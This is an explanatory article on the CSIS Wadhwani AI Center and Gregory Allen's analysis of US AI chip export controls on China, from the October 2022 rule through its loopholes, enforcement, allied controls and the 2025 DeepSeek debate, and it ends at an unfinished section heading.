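# The CSIS Wadhwani AI Center and Its Analysis of Chip Export Controls on China

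## The center and its October 2022 report

The Wadhwani AI Center is an AI policy program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan think tank in Washington. Its researchers study AI governance, AI's effect on the balance of power between states, and military uses of AI, according to CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* page. They also testify to Congress and brief officials. Much of the center's reputation comes from its analysis of the US export controls that limit China's access to AI chips. These chips are processors that do many calculations in parallel, and data centers use thousands of them together to train and run AI models.

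Gregory C. Allen, the center's founding director, worked at the Pentagon before joining CSIS. He had been a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and became chief of strategy and communications at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2019, according to CNAS's *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications* (2019). The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was then responsible for spreading AI through the US armed forces, and Allen later directed its strategy and policy. CSIS (2022) announced on April 14, 2022 that he had joined to lead a new AI Governance Project.

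CSIS launched the center a year later, on April 3, 2023, as the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee (CSIS, 2023). By January 2025 its name had been shortened to the Wadhwani AI Center, and Allen was still its director when his colleague Andrew Schwartz introduced him in the podcast transcript CSIS's *AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). On November 4, 2025, CSIS named Aalok Mehta director (CSIS, 2025). Mehta had worked on AI policy at Google, overseen domestic policy at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, and earlier served in the White House and at the Federal Communications Commission. His announced agenda is much broader than chips and includes data centers and the effects of AI on jobs.

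Allen stayed for a while as a senior adviser, his title on the page for his podcast, *The AI Policy Podcast*. On April 16, 2026, in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, he announced that he was leaving CSIS and handed the show to Mehta. He now runs his own firm, Decision Tree Research. His speaker's biography for a trade fair, SEMICON Taiwan's *Mr. Gregory Allen*, quotes The Economist as placing his 2022 report and a 2024 successor "very much at the center of the formulation of current U.S. policy". Speakers' biographies are promotional, but officials and critics have argued over the 2022 report ever since it came out.

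CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which Allen wrote in October 2022, predates the center by about six months. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, funded the report, and its funding was unrelated to Wadhwani's gift. CSIS takes no policy positions, so the judgments in the report are Allen's.

### Four restrictions on one supply chain

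Engineers at a firm such as Nvidia or AMD lay out an AI chip's circuits with design software. A factory, often in Taiwan, then builds the circuits on silicon with chipmaking equipment, which other firms assemble from specialized components. People in the field call a stage of this process a chokepoint when one country or a few firms dominate it and can deny it to everyone else. Allen counted four chokepoints that American firms held: chip designs, design software, chipmaking equipment and the components of that equipment.

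On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department used all four against China. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, set out the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Most of the rule requires companies to get a license from BIS before shipping certain items to China. BIS reviews most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses unless it sees a strong reason to approve. In Allen's reading, this made the license requirement a ban in practice.

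BIS set a performance threshold for AI chips and added every chip above it, along with computers containing such chips, to the Commerce Control List, which covers goods under export control. The restriction applies to all buyers in China, including American companies that run data centers there.

BIS used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, to keep Chinese buyers from turning to suppliers outside the United States. The rule covers items that are the direct product of certain US software or technology, or that come from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. If the seller knows that such an item is going to China, the seller needs a US license, even if the item never enters the United States. Because every advanced chip factory in the world depends on American machines, as Allen pointed out, the rule applies to would-be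 competitors of Nvidia in any country.

BIS also tried to stop China from combining many weaker chips instead. It required licenses for a range of lesser chips and computers if the seller knew they would go into a Chinese supercomputer. It defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of computing power at 64-bit precision (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second) within 41,600 cubic feet. Because this provision depends on what the seller knows, it is less effective against a buyer who lies.

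### The threshold

Allen described the chip threshold as covering chips that both perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and have an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters when thousands of chips work on one task. Allen explained that officials included it to restrict chips for large data centers without restricting the powerful processors in game consoles.

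His figure for interconnect speed matches the rule. (BIS adds up the traffic in both directions and leaves out traffic to ordinary working memory.) His figure for processing power is a simplification. BIS multiplies the number of operations by the length in bits of the numbers that the chip works on:

trillions of operations per second × bits per operation ≥ 4,800

A chip scores 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations at 16 bits, a common format for training AI models. This is the limit Allen reported. Reaching the same score takes 600 trillion operations at 8 bits, but only 150 trillion at 32 bits. A hypothetical chip that performs 400 trillion operations at 8 bits and 200 trillion at 16 bits would score 3,200 at both lengths and would not need a license, although 400 trillion is well over Allen's limit. Another that performs 250 trillion operations at 32 bits would score 8,000 and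 need a license if its interconnect were fast enough, although 250 trillion is under the limit. If a chip's score varies by bit length, BIS uses the highest. It bases the score on the maker's advertised maximum speed, but ignores the higher speeds that makers quote for data with many zeros.

Because the rule covered only chips that exceeded both the performance and interconnect limits, a chip with a slower interconnect could be exported to China however powerful it was. Nvidia soon redesigned its products to fit. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that whole paragraph of the rule with new limits.

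### Design, manufacture and the machines behind them

Chinese companies cut off from Nvidia could design their own AI chips, but they would need chip design software, called electronic design automation. Three firms lead that market: Synopsys, Cadence and Mentor Graphics, which belongs to Siemens of Germany. All three have most of their staff in the United States. Allen wrote that the new policy would choke off China's access to their products.

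BIS used a less direct legal mechanism, targeting the point when a Chinese designer sends a finished chip design to a factory abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, no factory anywhere may make an above-threshold chip for China without a US license. BIS also requires a license to send the production data for such a chip out of China if a company headquartered in China developed the data using US software. A Chinese firm with a pirated copy of the software, or one it bought years ago, can therefore still design the chip, but it has to find a factory inside China to make it, and those factories were years behind.

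BIS went further for 28 organizations already on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exports need a license. For these 28, the requirement had covered American goods, and the new rule extended it to a broad range of foreign goods made with US technology. In Allen's reading, they could no longer have chips of any type manufactured abroad, whether for AI or not. He compared this to the earlier measures that had driven HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, out of the market for several years. He wrote that the aim was to put the 28 "chip design and supercomputing firms" out of business.

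That description fits only part of the list, such as the seven national supercomputing centers and chip designers like Phytium. The list also includes universities, among them the Beijing Institute of Technology, which presumably no one intended to close, and firms known for surveillance cameras and face recognition, such as Dahua and SenseTime. BIS kept case-by-case review of some items for SenseTime and another AI company, Yitu.

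Allen's account also overstates the controls on software. BIS controlled software "specially designed" to develop or produce the listed chips and machines. A general design program that engineers use for both phone chips and AI chips appears to fall outside that wording. Later events support this narrower reading, because BIS would have had little left to restrict in 2025 if the October 2022 controls had already cut China off from design software. On May 29, 2025, BIS sent Synopsys a letter with new restrictions on sales to China, and on July 2 it withdrew them, according to Synopsys (2025). At that point Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens together still held more than 70 percent of the Chinese market for design software, as reported in MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

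With foreign factories closed to them, Chinese designers would have to rely on domestic ones, and here BIS restricted chipmaking equipment in two ways. It put certain advanced machines on the control list for all of China, mainly ones that deposit extremely thin layers of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. It then added an end-use control, a restriction that depends on what the buyer will do with an item. A seller needs a license for anything under US export jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it will help make chips at a Chinese factory that produces any of the following:

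- logic chips (processors) at the 16- or 14-nanometer generation or better, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those generations
- short-term memory chips, called DRAM, at 18 nanometers or better
- long-term storage chips, called NAND, with 128 or more layers

Smaller nanometer figures indicate more advanced manufacturing. To show how old the technology at the controls' threshold was, Allen used the 14-nanometer generation, which Intel began mass-producing in 2014 and SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips, reached only years later. The U.S. government had traditionally tried to keep China two generations behind. Allen argued that it was now trying to push China below the level it had already reached, by cutting off supplies to SMIC's 14-nanometer line and the best factories of the memory maker YMTC.

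BIS also required licenses for Americans who service equipment at these factories or help to ship it, even where the equipment is foreign and otherwise beyond US control. Chipmaking machines need constant attention from the supplier's engineers, and Allen expected this dependence on support staff and spare parts to make evasion especially hard. As the one concession, factories in China that belong to companies from the United States or a list of friendly countries get a case-by-case review instead of the presumption of denial.

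China could still try to build the machines itself, so BIS also restricted the components. Under another end-use control, sellers need a license for items that they know will be used to develop or produce chipmaking equipment in China. Allen described this control as covering components and other items on the Commerce Control List, but its text applies to "any item subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), which includes many everyday goods that are not on the list. Allen considered components the most durable of the four American advantages. Without US parts, he wrote, Chinese toolmakers would have to repeat seven decades of American work.

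### Why Allen thought the parts belonged together

The October rule came out during a debate over chip export controls. On September 1, 2022, it became public that the Commerce Department was blocking Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, and critics spent the month arguing that this would backfire. They reasoned that Chinese chip designers had been stuck, because they could not win customers from Nvidia, whose chips were better, and could not improve without customers.

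Nvidia accounted for 95 percent of AI chip sales in China, according to a Fubon Securities estimate cited by Allen. The quality of its chips was only part of the reason. Programmers write AI software with CUDA, Nvidia's parallel computing platform, and customers who leave Nvidia have to solve many hard problems that CUDA already handles. A US ban would free Chinese chip designers from this disadvantage, since every Chinese AI company would have to buy from them. All would then have a reason to build a rival to CUDA, which might one day compete with Nvidia outside China too.

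Allen called this reasoning sound but replied that it described a ban on chips alone, whereas the October rule also restricted chip production. Each restriction blocks the obvious response to the one before it: Chinese designers might now get the customers and the money, but foreign factories could not build their chips, domestic factories could not buy the machines to make them, and domestic toolmakers could not buy the parts for those machines.

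The critics' argument therefore applies again if any of the later restrictions fails. If Chinese factories can produce decent AI chips in quantity on machines they already own, the chip ban gives those chips a protected market, as the critics feared. Allen noticed this danger. China had been buying far more equipment than its market needed because it expected a ban, and he wrote that the consequences of this hoarding were not yet clear.

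Allen also argued that the ban had to cover all of China. Earlier US policy had tried to deny chips to the Chinese military while allowing free sales to Chinese companies. In his view, China's strategy of military-civil fusion, which ties commercial technology firms closely to the armed forces, was making that separation impossible. BIS gave a similar reason in the rule itself, stating that fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for military use and so weakens any control that depends on the exporter knowing how an item will be used.

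Allen's main evidence was a case from 2015. The Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a license to ship its Xeon processors for certain Chinese supercomputers. Intel applied, and the department refused, as the company confirmed to The Register (2015). In February 2015 the government put four Chinese supercomputing institutions, including the National University of Defense Technology, on its restricted list over alleged "nuclear explosive activities", according to CIO's *US blocks Intel from selling Xeon chips to Chinese supercomputer projects*. Allen wrote that the university used shell companies to get the forbidden Xeon chips and built new world-leading supercomputers with them.

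The refusal and the listing are on record. The argument depends on the evasion afterwards, but that is Allen's own claim, and neither news report from 2015 could have confirmed it. Even if he is right, the case is awkward for him, because it shows that a determined Chinese buyer got around American export controls, and a wider ban gives many more buyers a reason to try. The wider ban does, however, mean that chips have to be smuggled across a border. Without it, a shell company can order them and pass them on to the military inside China.

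Allen also expected the controls to have more effect over time. He reported that the administration planned to keep the threshold fixed, so that China would stay at the 2022 level while everyone else got faster chips. For instance, if the best chips doubled in performance every two years, a buyer held to the limit would have an eighth of the best available performance after six years. Allen summarized the message to China: "We and our allies are going there. You can't come." This reasoning also assumes that Chinese factories cannot make chips that exceed the threshold.

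Allen often used fierce language, describing the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill", while BIS wrote about military modernization, weapons design and surveillance. But he did not think Washington was trying to wreck the Chinese economy, and he contrasted the controls with the much broader measures against Russia earlier that year. Some critics objected that the United States was using up its leverage too early, since China would now work harder to escape it. Allen answered that it was using some of its leverage to preserve the rest, and he linked the controls to the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which set aside $52.7 billion for the American chip industry.

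### Six gaps

Allen approved of the policy, calling it "astutely targeted", but he ended the report by listing six weaknesses that he wanted the administration to fix quickly.

1. Chinese-owned companies abroad. The chip controls follow the location of the buyer, so a US firm in China cannot buy the chips and a Chinese firm in India can. Allen imagined Chinese cloud companies ordering 10 percent more chips than they needed for dozens of foreign data centers and smuggling the surplus home. (Renting chips abroad, which requires no smuggling, became a dispute later.) He added that no US export control turned on a company's country of ownership. That was not quite so, because BIS had used the location of a company's headquarters in this very rule, for chip designs leaving China and for foreign-owned factories there. It had not done so for buyers of chips.

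2. Slow additions to the Entity List. Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer of AI chips, was missing from it, although its customers included blacklisted firms that supplied the military with supercomputers. A Chinese buyer can set up a new shell company within days or weeks. Allen saw some relief in a rule change of the same day, which let the Commerce Department block exports to a suspect organization in 60 days, but he wanted every Chinese AI chip designer listed.

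3. Older chips. The controls left alone the generations above 28 nanometers, which go into washing machines, cars, aircraft and infrastructure. China's share of the world's chipmaking capacity had risen from 9 percent in 2011 to 16 percent in 2021, nearly all of it in older types. Allen worried that China might gain a chokepoint of its own there.

4. Open-source design tools paid for by the United States. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was funding open technology that might compete with the products of American chip companies, and that China could use without any license. Allen was tentative here and admitted that the public descriptions of the programs were too thin to settle the matter.

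5. Acting alone. The administration had consulted its allies, but the controls were American only. Taiwan signaled on October 8 that its companies would comply. Allen thought that Europe, Japan and South Korea had to join as well, because their firms hold strong positions in other parts of the supply chain, and he expected this to be hard. The milder treatment of foreign-owned factories in China would help with South Korea, which had invested heavily in them.

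6. The resources of BIS. Allen suggested that this gap was perhaps the most important. The controls cost China and Russia tens of billions of dollars, so evading them had become a very good investment, while most of the recent growth in the BIS budget had gone to unrelated duties such as licensing exports of small firearms. BIS itself expected the new rule to bring in about 1,700 more license applications a year. Allen asked for more money and staff, and for the intelligence agencies to treat export enforcement as a mission of their own.

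## Loopholes, enforcement and allied controls, 2022 to January 2025

### The A800 and H800

The chip threshold failed first, though it was not among the six gaps in the controls that the 2022 report listed. Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of the time, reached both of the threshold's limits. Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, against a limit of 4,800, and its interconnect runs at exactly the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia instead offered Chinese customers the A800, which was legal because it fell short of one limit. It has the same processing power but an interconnect speed of 400 gigabytes per second, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the think tank's economics program. Nvidia then did much the same with the A100's more powerful successor, the H100, to make the H800.

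Allen later explained how officials had missed this. He wrote CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* in early 2025 after talking to people in government and industry. Officials had expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower chip from 2017. They knew that Nvidia might design a new chip that exceeded only one of the two limits, but they assumed this would take several years, as new AI chips usually do. They did not know about the tiny electrical fuses that Nvidia can blow to switch off a faulty part of a chip. Chip designers build in spare circuits so that a small flaw need not ruin the whole chip. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their interconnect without reducing their processing power, and the H800 took only minor re-engineering.

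Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022. It changed the rule in October 2023, a year after the original controls. Nvidia's sales to China in that year exceeded $9 billion, although the figure includes chips of little use for AI. The Chinese AI lab DeepSeek used H800s. In CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* (2023), Allen put the reported performance penalty for training large models on the reduced chips at 10 to 30 percent.

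In the October 2023 update, BIS dropped interconnect speed from the test. Any chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a license, which caught both the A800 and the H800. A data-center chip that scored 1,600 or more also needed one if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92. Without this second condition, a buyer could have wired together many small, efficient chips that each stayed under 4,800. For example, a 250-square-millimeter chip that scores 1,600 has a density of 6.4 and needs a license, but an 800-square-millimeter chip with the same score has a density of only 2, so it can be sold without one.

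BIS also addressed the first gap on Allen's list. The chip restrictions now applied to all companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, although these companies could still rent the chips abroad. BIS also extended the license requirement to 43 more countries to discourage resale.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned another chip to get around the limits, she would "control it the very next day." Nvidia had already prepared the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits, and at one point expected to sell more than a million in China in 2024. The H20 was still legal to sell there when the Biden administration left office.

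By 2023, Allen had also noticed a complication in his earlier argument that a fixed threshold would hurt China more each year. Huawei does not have to obey an American limit on interconnect speed. If Nvidia's legal chips fall far enough behind, Chinese customers will eventually do better with a Chinese chip, even one made with an older manufacturing process. The older process may be less of a handicap than it sounds, since Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, attributed only a two-and-a-half-fold gain to better manufacturing, out of a thousandfold improvement in AI training over ten years. A strict chip limit therefore makes the controls on chipmaking equipment more important.

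### A small agency and large smugglers

Allen had called the resources of BIS perhaps the most important gap of all. In CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, written before the November 2024 election, he reported that BIS had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to oversee trillions of dollars in trade across hundreds of categories of goods, including semiconductors. Meanwhile, reporters at The Information, a technology news site, had found at least eight networks smuggling AI chips into China, each with deals worth more than $100 million, for a total of more than four times BIS's annual budget.

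The smuggling figures come from participants, who gave the reporters evidence of their deals. No official count exists to check them against, but the timing makes sense. Few buyers had a reason to smuggle while the A800 and H800 were on sale, and Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told CSIS that large operations were bringing in H100s by early 2024. Fixing the threshold had therefore given BIS's investigators much more work.

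Another of Allen's clues is weaker because it relies on where Nvidia sends its bills. In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* (2024), he pointed out that Nvidia's quarterly revenue from Singapore had risen from less than $1 billion in late 2022 to nearly $8 billion in the third quarter of 2024, and suggested that smuggling might be part of the reason. A few months later, he reported that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue by billing address but only 2 percent by shipping address. Most of the chips billed to Singapore never went there, and the billing data don't show where they ended up.

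Allen also thought that chip companies had too little reason to help prevent smuggling. In every scheme that reporters had described, the manufacturer received its full price before the smuggling began. Its only financial reason to prevent this was the risk of a fine. The largest administrative penalty in BIS's history was $300 million, while the Chinese market for AI chips was worth tens of billions of dollars a year.

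He repeated his call for more money and staff, and for help from the intelligence agencies, which had supported export enforcement during the Cold War. In 2023 Congress was about to refuse BIS even a budget increase to match inflation. The agency has since lost many people, including experts who negotiated earlier agreements with allies, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

More money would not have solved every problem. BIS also issues advisory opinions, letters in which it decides, for instance, whether a particular factory counts as advanced. It seldom publishes them and does not have to consult other departments. Industry sources told CSIS that these letters had considerably expanded legal equipment sales to China.

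### Dutch and Japanese machines

American firms lead in the machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip, but Dutch and Japanese companies dominate lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the silicon. They held more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, as Allen noted in CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* (2023). The Netherlands and Japan could therefore deny China machines that the United States could not. They could also ruin the American policy if their companies built substitutes for the machines that US firms had stopped selling. Allen estimated that China would need decades to replace those American machines on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

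The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 and kept its terms secret, probably to avoid Chinese retaliation. Sources confirmed to CSIS that the Dutch and Japanese had agreed to restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment and to stop their companies from selling China substitutes for the American machines. The Netherlands had already stopped licensing exports to China of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced type of lithography equipment, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. So Allen inferred that the new restrictions would also cover immersion machines, an older type that uses deep ultraviolet light.

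Allen was roughly right. The Dutch restricted only the most advanced immersion machines at first and extended the controls to less advanced ones in September 2024. But his claim that Washington's gamble on moving first had "paid off" was premature. The Dutch and Japanese announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan's controls didn't take effect until late July and the Dutch ones until September, and Dutch firms could complete deliveries under existing licenses until January 1, 2024. Chinese factories used the time to stock up on equipment. According to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan.

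In CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) examined how far allies could restrict exports under their own laws. They compared the United States with the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

| What the control covers | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes, including rules for China alone | Yes, but generally without singling out China |
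| Named buyers | Entity List | None in the EU; narrower lists in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Uses of otherwise uncontrolled goods | Includes advanced chipmaking in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and other military uses |
| Services by a country's own citizens and firms | Includes support for advanced chip factories in China | Weapons-related uses only |
| Foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

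Because of these differences, after 2022 an American engineer needed a license to service an advanced Chinese factory, while a Dutch or Japanese engineer did not. Dutch and Japanese firms could also keep selling parts to Chinese toolmakers. Controls that cover only exports from a country's own territory are easy to avoid, as Japan had found in 2019 when it restricted exports of certain chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which was legal and defeated the purpose of the restrictions.

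Still, Allen and Goldston did not think that weak laws explained the delay, because both countries had used existing powers. Japan acted under a 1949 law, and the Dutch under a European provision on public security. That leaves clumsy American diplomacy or a lack of political will, and Allen and Goldston did not say which was to blame. South Korea did not join the agreement, and industry sources told CSIS that South Korean firms were selling China spare parts and training Chinese staff. *The Post-October 7 World*, by Allen, Yeon and colleagues, is the center's collection of essays on allied views. Wonho Yeon's essay in it reflects South Korea's reluctance to be seen taking sides, as it calls for quietly increasing coordination with Washington.

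### The Mate 60 Pro

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro smartphone on August 29, 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China. Huawei's HiSilicon had designed its main processor, and SMIC had manufactured it using a 7-nanometer process. Chinese state media declared the American controls a failure. The phone was also a test of Allen's analysis, because his 2022 report had described a policy meant to push SMIC back to chips less advanced than 14 nanometers, cut off YMTC's best memory lines and drive listed chip designers out of business.

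SMIC's advanced production line had survived and improved. The company was already selling 7-nanometer chips by July 2022, before the October controls, and possibly a year earlier. Factories can reuse most 14-nanometer equipment to make 7-nanometer chips; industry sources told CSIS that the share sometimes exceeds 90 percent. When BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it applied the presumption of denial only to items "uniquely required" for chips at 10 nanometers or below. Apart from EUV machines, almost nothing met that description. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved nearly $42 billion in licenses for SMIC's suppliers. SMIC bought what equipment it could, and already had most of what it needed by October 2022.

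It may also have broken the law afterwards, but this is less certain. One industry source described illegal diversion of parts and materials as "rampant", while others said rumors about complete machines were entirely false.

YMTC suffered more. It had to abandon plans for a 232-layer storage chip, and in December 2022 BIS put it on the Entity List with a presumption of denial for everything under US jurisdiction, a much harsher measure than SMIC faced. Yet by autumn 2023 YMTC was reportedly preparing to resume advanced production with government subsidies, better Chinese tools, Dutch and Japanese machines, and American equipment it had bought earlier. Expecting restrictions, the company had begun removing American suppliers in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, and more than 800 people worked on the effort.

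The prediction about chip designers was the least accurate. It was modeled on HiSilicon, which was back in the market for advanced phone chips three years after losing access to foreign factories. Allen judged its design work as good as ever, though it had most likely used pirated American design software. SenseTime, one of the 28 organizations under the strictest rules, was still in business in 2024 and looking for AI chips, and the processor designer Phytium also survived. BIS added Cambricon to the Entity List in December 2022, as Allen had urged, but in early 2025 he still counted it among China's AI chip designers.

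Allen answered that a policy can miss some of its goals and still be worth having. By December 2024 he was arguing that the controls' greatest effects were still to come, because the computing power behind the best AI models was growing about tenfold a year and China, without EUV machines, might stay at low-volume 7- and 5-nanometer production for many years. This argument fits the part of the 2022 report about denying China the "future of AI" better than it fits his 2023 account, in which he described the goal as making Chinese factories shut down their advanced lines or convert them to older products. Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, had claimed that the controls would do this.

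The evidence for a slowdown at SMIC also depends on which of Allen's figures is used. In 2024 he wrote that SMIC had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometer wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) a month and was stuck in the low tens of thousands. But his 2023 report cites a 2020 plan for 35,000 a month at the factory concerned. The controls did enormous damage if the first target is used, but by the second SMIC was behind and still within reach of its goal. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, provided stronger support for Allen's view in July 2024, when he said that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

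### Did the controls speed China up?

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, warned in 2023 that the controls risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". In September 2023 China was preparing a new $40 billion state fund for semiconductors, and it let chip companies deduct 120 percent of their research costs from taxable income. Huawei was leading a government-backed effort to replace American technology at every stage, from design software to cloud computing.

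Allen replied in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (2024) that China had wanted to make its own chipmaking equipment long before the controls. A 2015 government roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's 90- to 32-nanometer equipment by 2020. China also came to dominate solar cells, where the United States had imposed no controls. Research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

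Allen conceded that the controls had made Beijing and Chinese companies more eager to use domestic equipment. But he argued that motivation was not enough, and that the 2022 controls had also cut Chinese toolmakers off from the foreign parts and expertise they used to buy. The slower growth is consistent with this, but Allen acknowledged that it could also have occurred because Chinese factories were buying so much foreign equipment ahead of future controls that they temporarily needed less from domestic firms. In 2023, Chinese toolmakers supplied only 10 to 15 percent of their home market, almost all of it for older chips.

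American toolmakers adapted too, by moving production abroad. In 2021, the three largest toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times total U.S. exports of chipmaking equipment there. By 2024, the ratio was 3.1.

### The last Biden rules

BIS tried to close several of these gaps on December 2, 2024. Its two new rules covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2024). They also added 140 organizations to the Entity List. Under an expanded foreign direct product rule, US controls could reach any chipmaking machine containing even one chip made with American equipment, which in practice meant every chipmaking machine in the world. BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls, which rewarded Japan and the Netherlands and put pressure on South Korea.

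The rules also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor fast enough to avoid delaying its calculations. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it, and Chinese designers such as Huawei depended on these suppliers. BIS barred sales to China, and to Chinese-owned firms anywhere, of memory that moves more than 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter.

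Allen considered most of this sensible but late. Reports of the memory restrictions had appeared in late July, and Chinese companies were stockpiling by early August, four months before the rules came out. He later compared the result to "attacking without the surprise". BIS had also left CXMT, China's strongest maker of short-term memory, off the Entity List. CXMT was one of only two Chinese firms with a credible path to advanced high-bandwidth memory. BIS did list the other, YMTC's subsidiary XMC, but gave it an exemption for less advanced equipment, which Allen feared XMC would later put to forbidden uses. He wanted controls that were "speedy, simple, and frequently updated", even if they were less precise.

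On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Framework to keep China from obtaining AI technology through third countries. Under its worldwide licensing system, companies could export freely to about 20 allies, faced limits on exports to most other countries and could not sell to US adversaries, according to Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025). The framework also restricted exports of the weights of advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

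The center's researchers thought the framework gave the United States leverage but also caused friction with other countries. Singapore, which was not in the top group, arrested three people accused of helping to smuggle AI chips to China, and Allen thought concern about its status might have been part of the reason. Allen and Goldston reported the European Commission's objection that EU member states should be able to buy American chips "without limitations". On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the framework's requirements, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told BIS officials not to enforce it.

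## DeepSeek, Huawei and the dispute over whether the controls work, 2025 to 2026

On January 20, 2025, the day President Biden left office, DeepSeek released its R1 AI model. Within a week its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a single day. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, since a Chinese lab had apparently come close to the best American models for a few million dollars. Allen, writing as the center's director, disagreed in a long CSIS report in March 2025. Much of the report's new information comes from unnamed officials and industry sources.

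### What $5.576 million paid for

The famous figure comes from DeepSeek's paper on V3, a model it had released a month before R1. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) on Nvidia's H800, the slowed-down chip for the Chinese market. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, the cost is:

2,788,000 chip-hours × $2 = $5,576,000

About 2,000 chips could do this work in 58 days. But the sum covers only the final, successful training run. It leaves out the cost of buying the chips, the hundreds of experiments that came first, and the computing power needed to answer users' questions afterwards. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, already had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s by mid-2022, before the controls, and had spent about $180 million on two data centers. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, put the two companies' total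 spending on AI servers at $1.63 billion. Allen did not accuse DeepSeek of deception, because it had explained in its paper what the figure included.

DeepSeek would have had a reason to lie about which chips it used, since the more powerful H100 was never legal in China, but Allen thought the claim about V3 was plausible. As the analyst Ben Thompson had noticed, many of DeepSeek's techniques are most useful on chips with a slow interconnect, and a lab with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop them. This does not rule out smuggled H100s elsewhere in the company's data centers.

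### Did scarcity make Chinese labs efficient?

The same observation also supports the critics' case. Angela Zhang, a law professor, argued that Chinese efficiency was a direct response to the restrictions and that "the US has inadvertently spurred its innovation". Allen conceded that DeepSeek had concentrated on methods suited to the H800 because this was the most attractive research available to it, but he had three replies to the larger claim.

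Allen replied first that every leading lab, American or Chinese, was already trying to get more out of its chips. The research institute Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms were improving AI performance about threefold a year, and DeepSeek's results were in line with that trend. This is the best supported of his replies because it rests on a measured trend, but it shows only that someone would have made such advances at about this time. The trend can't explain why a Chinese lab made them, which Allen himself found surprising.

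Allen's second reply was that critics should compare China with what it would have been without the controls. He thought it "entirely possible" that China would already be ahead of the United States. This is conjecture, although Chinese labs were clearly short of chips. DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users when R1 became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a lack of computing power was a far more likely cause. He also cited a remark by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Allen took this to be the penalty for using H800s instead of H100s, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 to 30 percent penalty he had reported in 2023.

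Finally, Allen argued that the controls had sent scarce chips to American buyers. Nvidia could sell every chip that TSMC, its Taiwanese manufacturer, could make, so any chip it did not sell to China went to someone else. Chips were so scarce that, by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison's account, he and Elon Musk begged Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for more over dinner. The number of chips the controls redirected can only be inferred, but they did not redirect all of them. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, using factory capacity that could have served American customers.

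### Counting Huawei's chips

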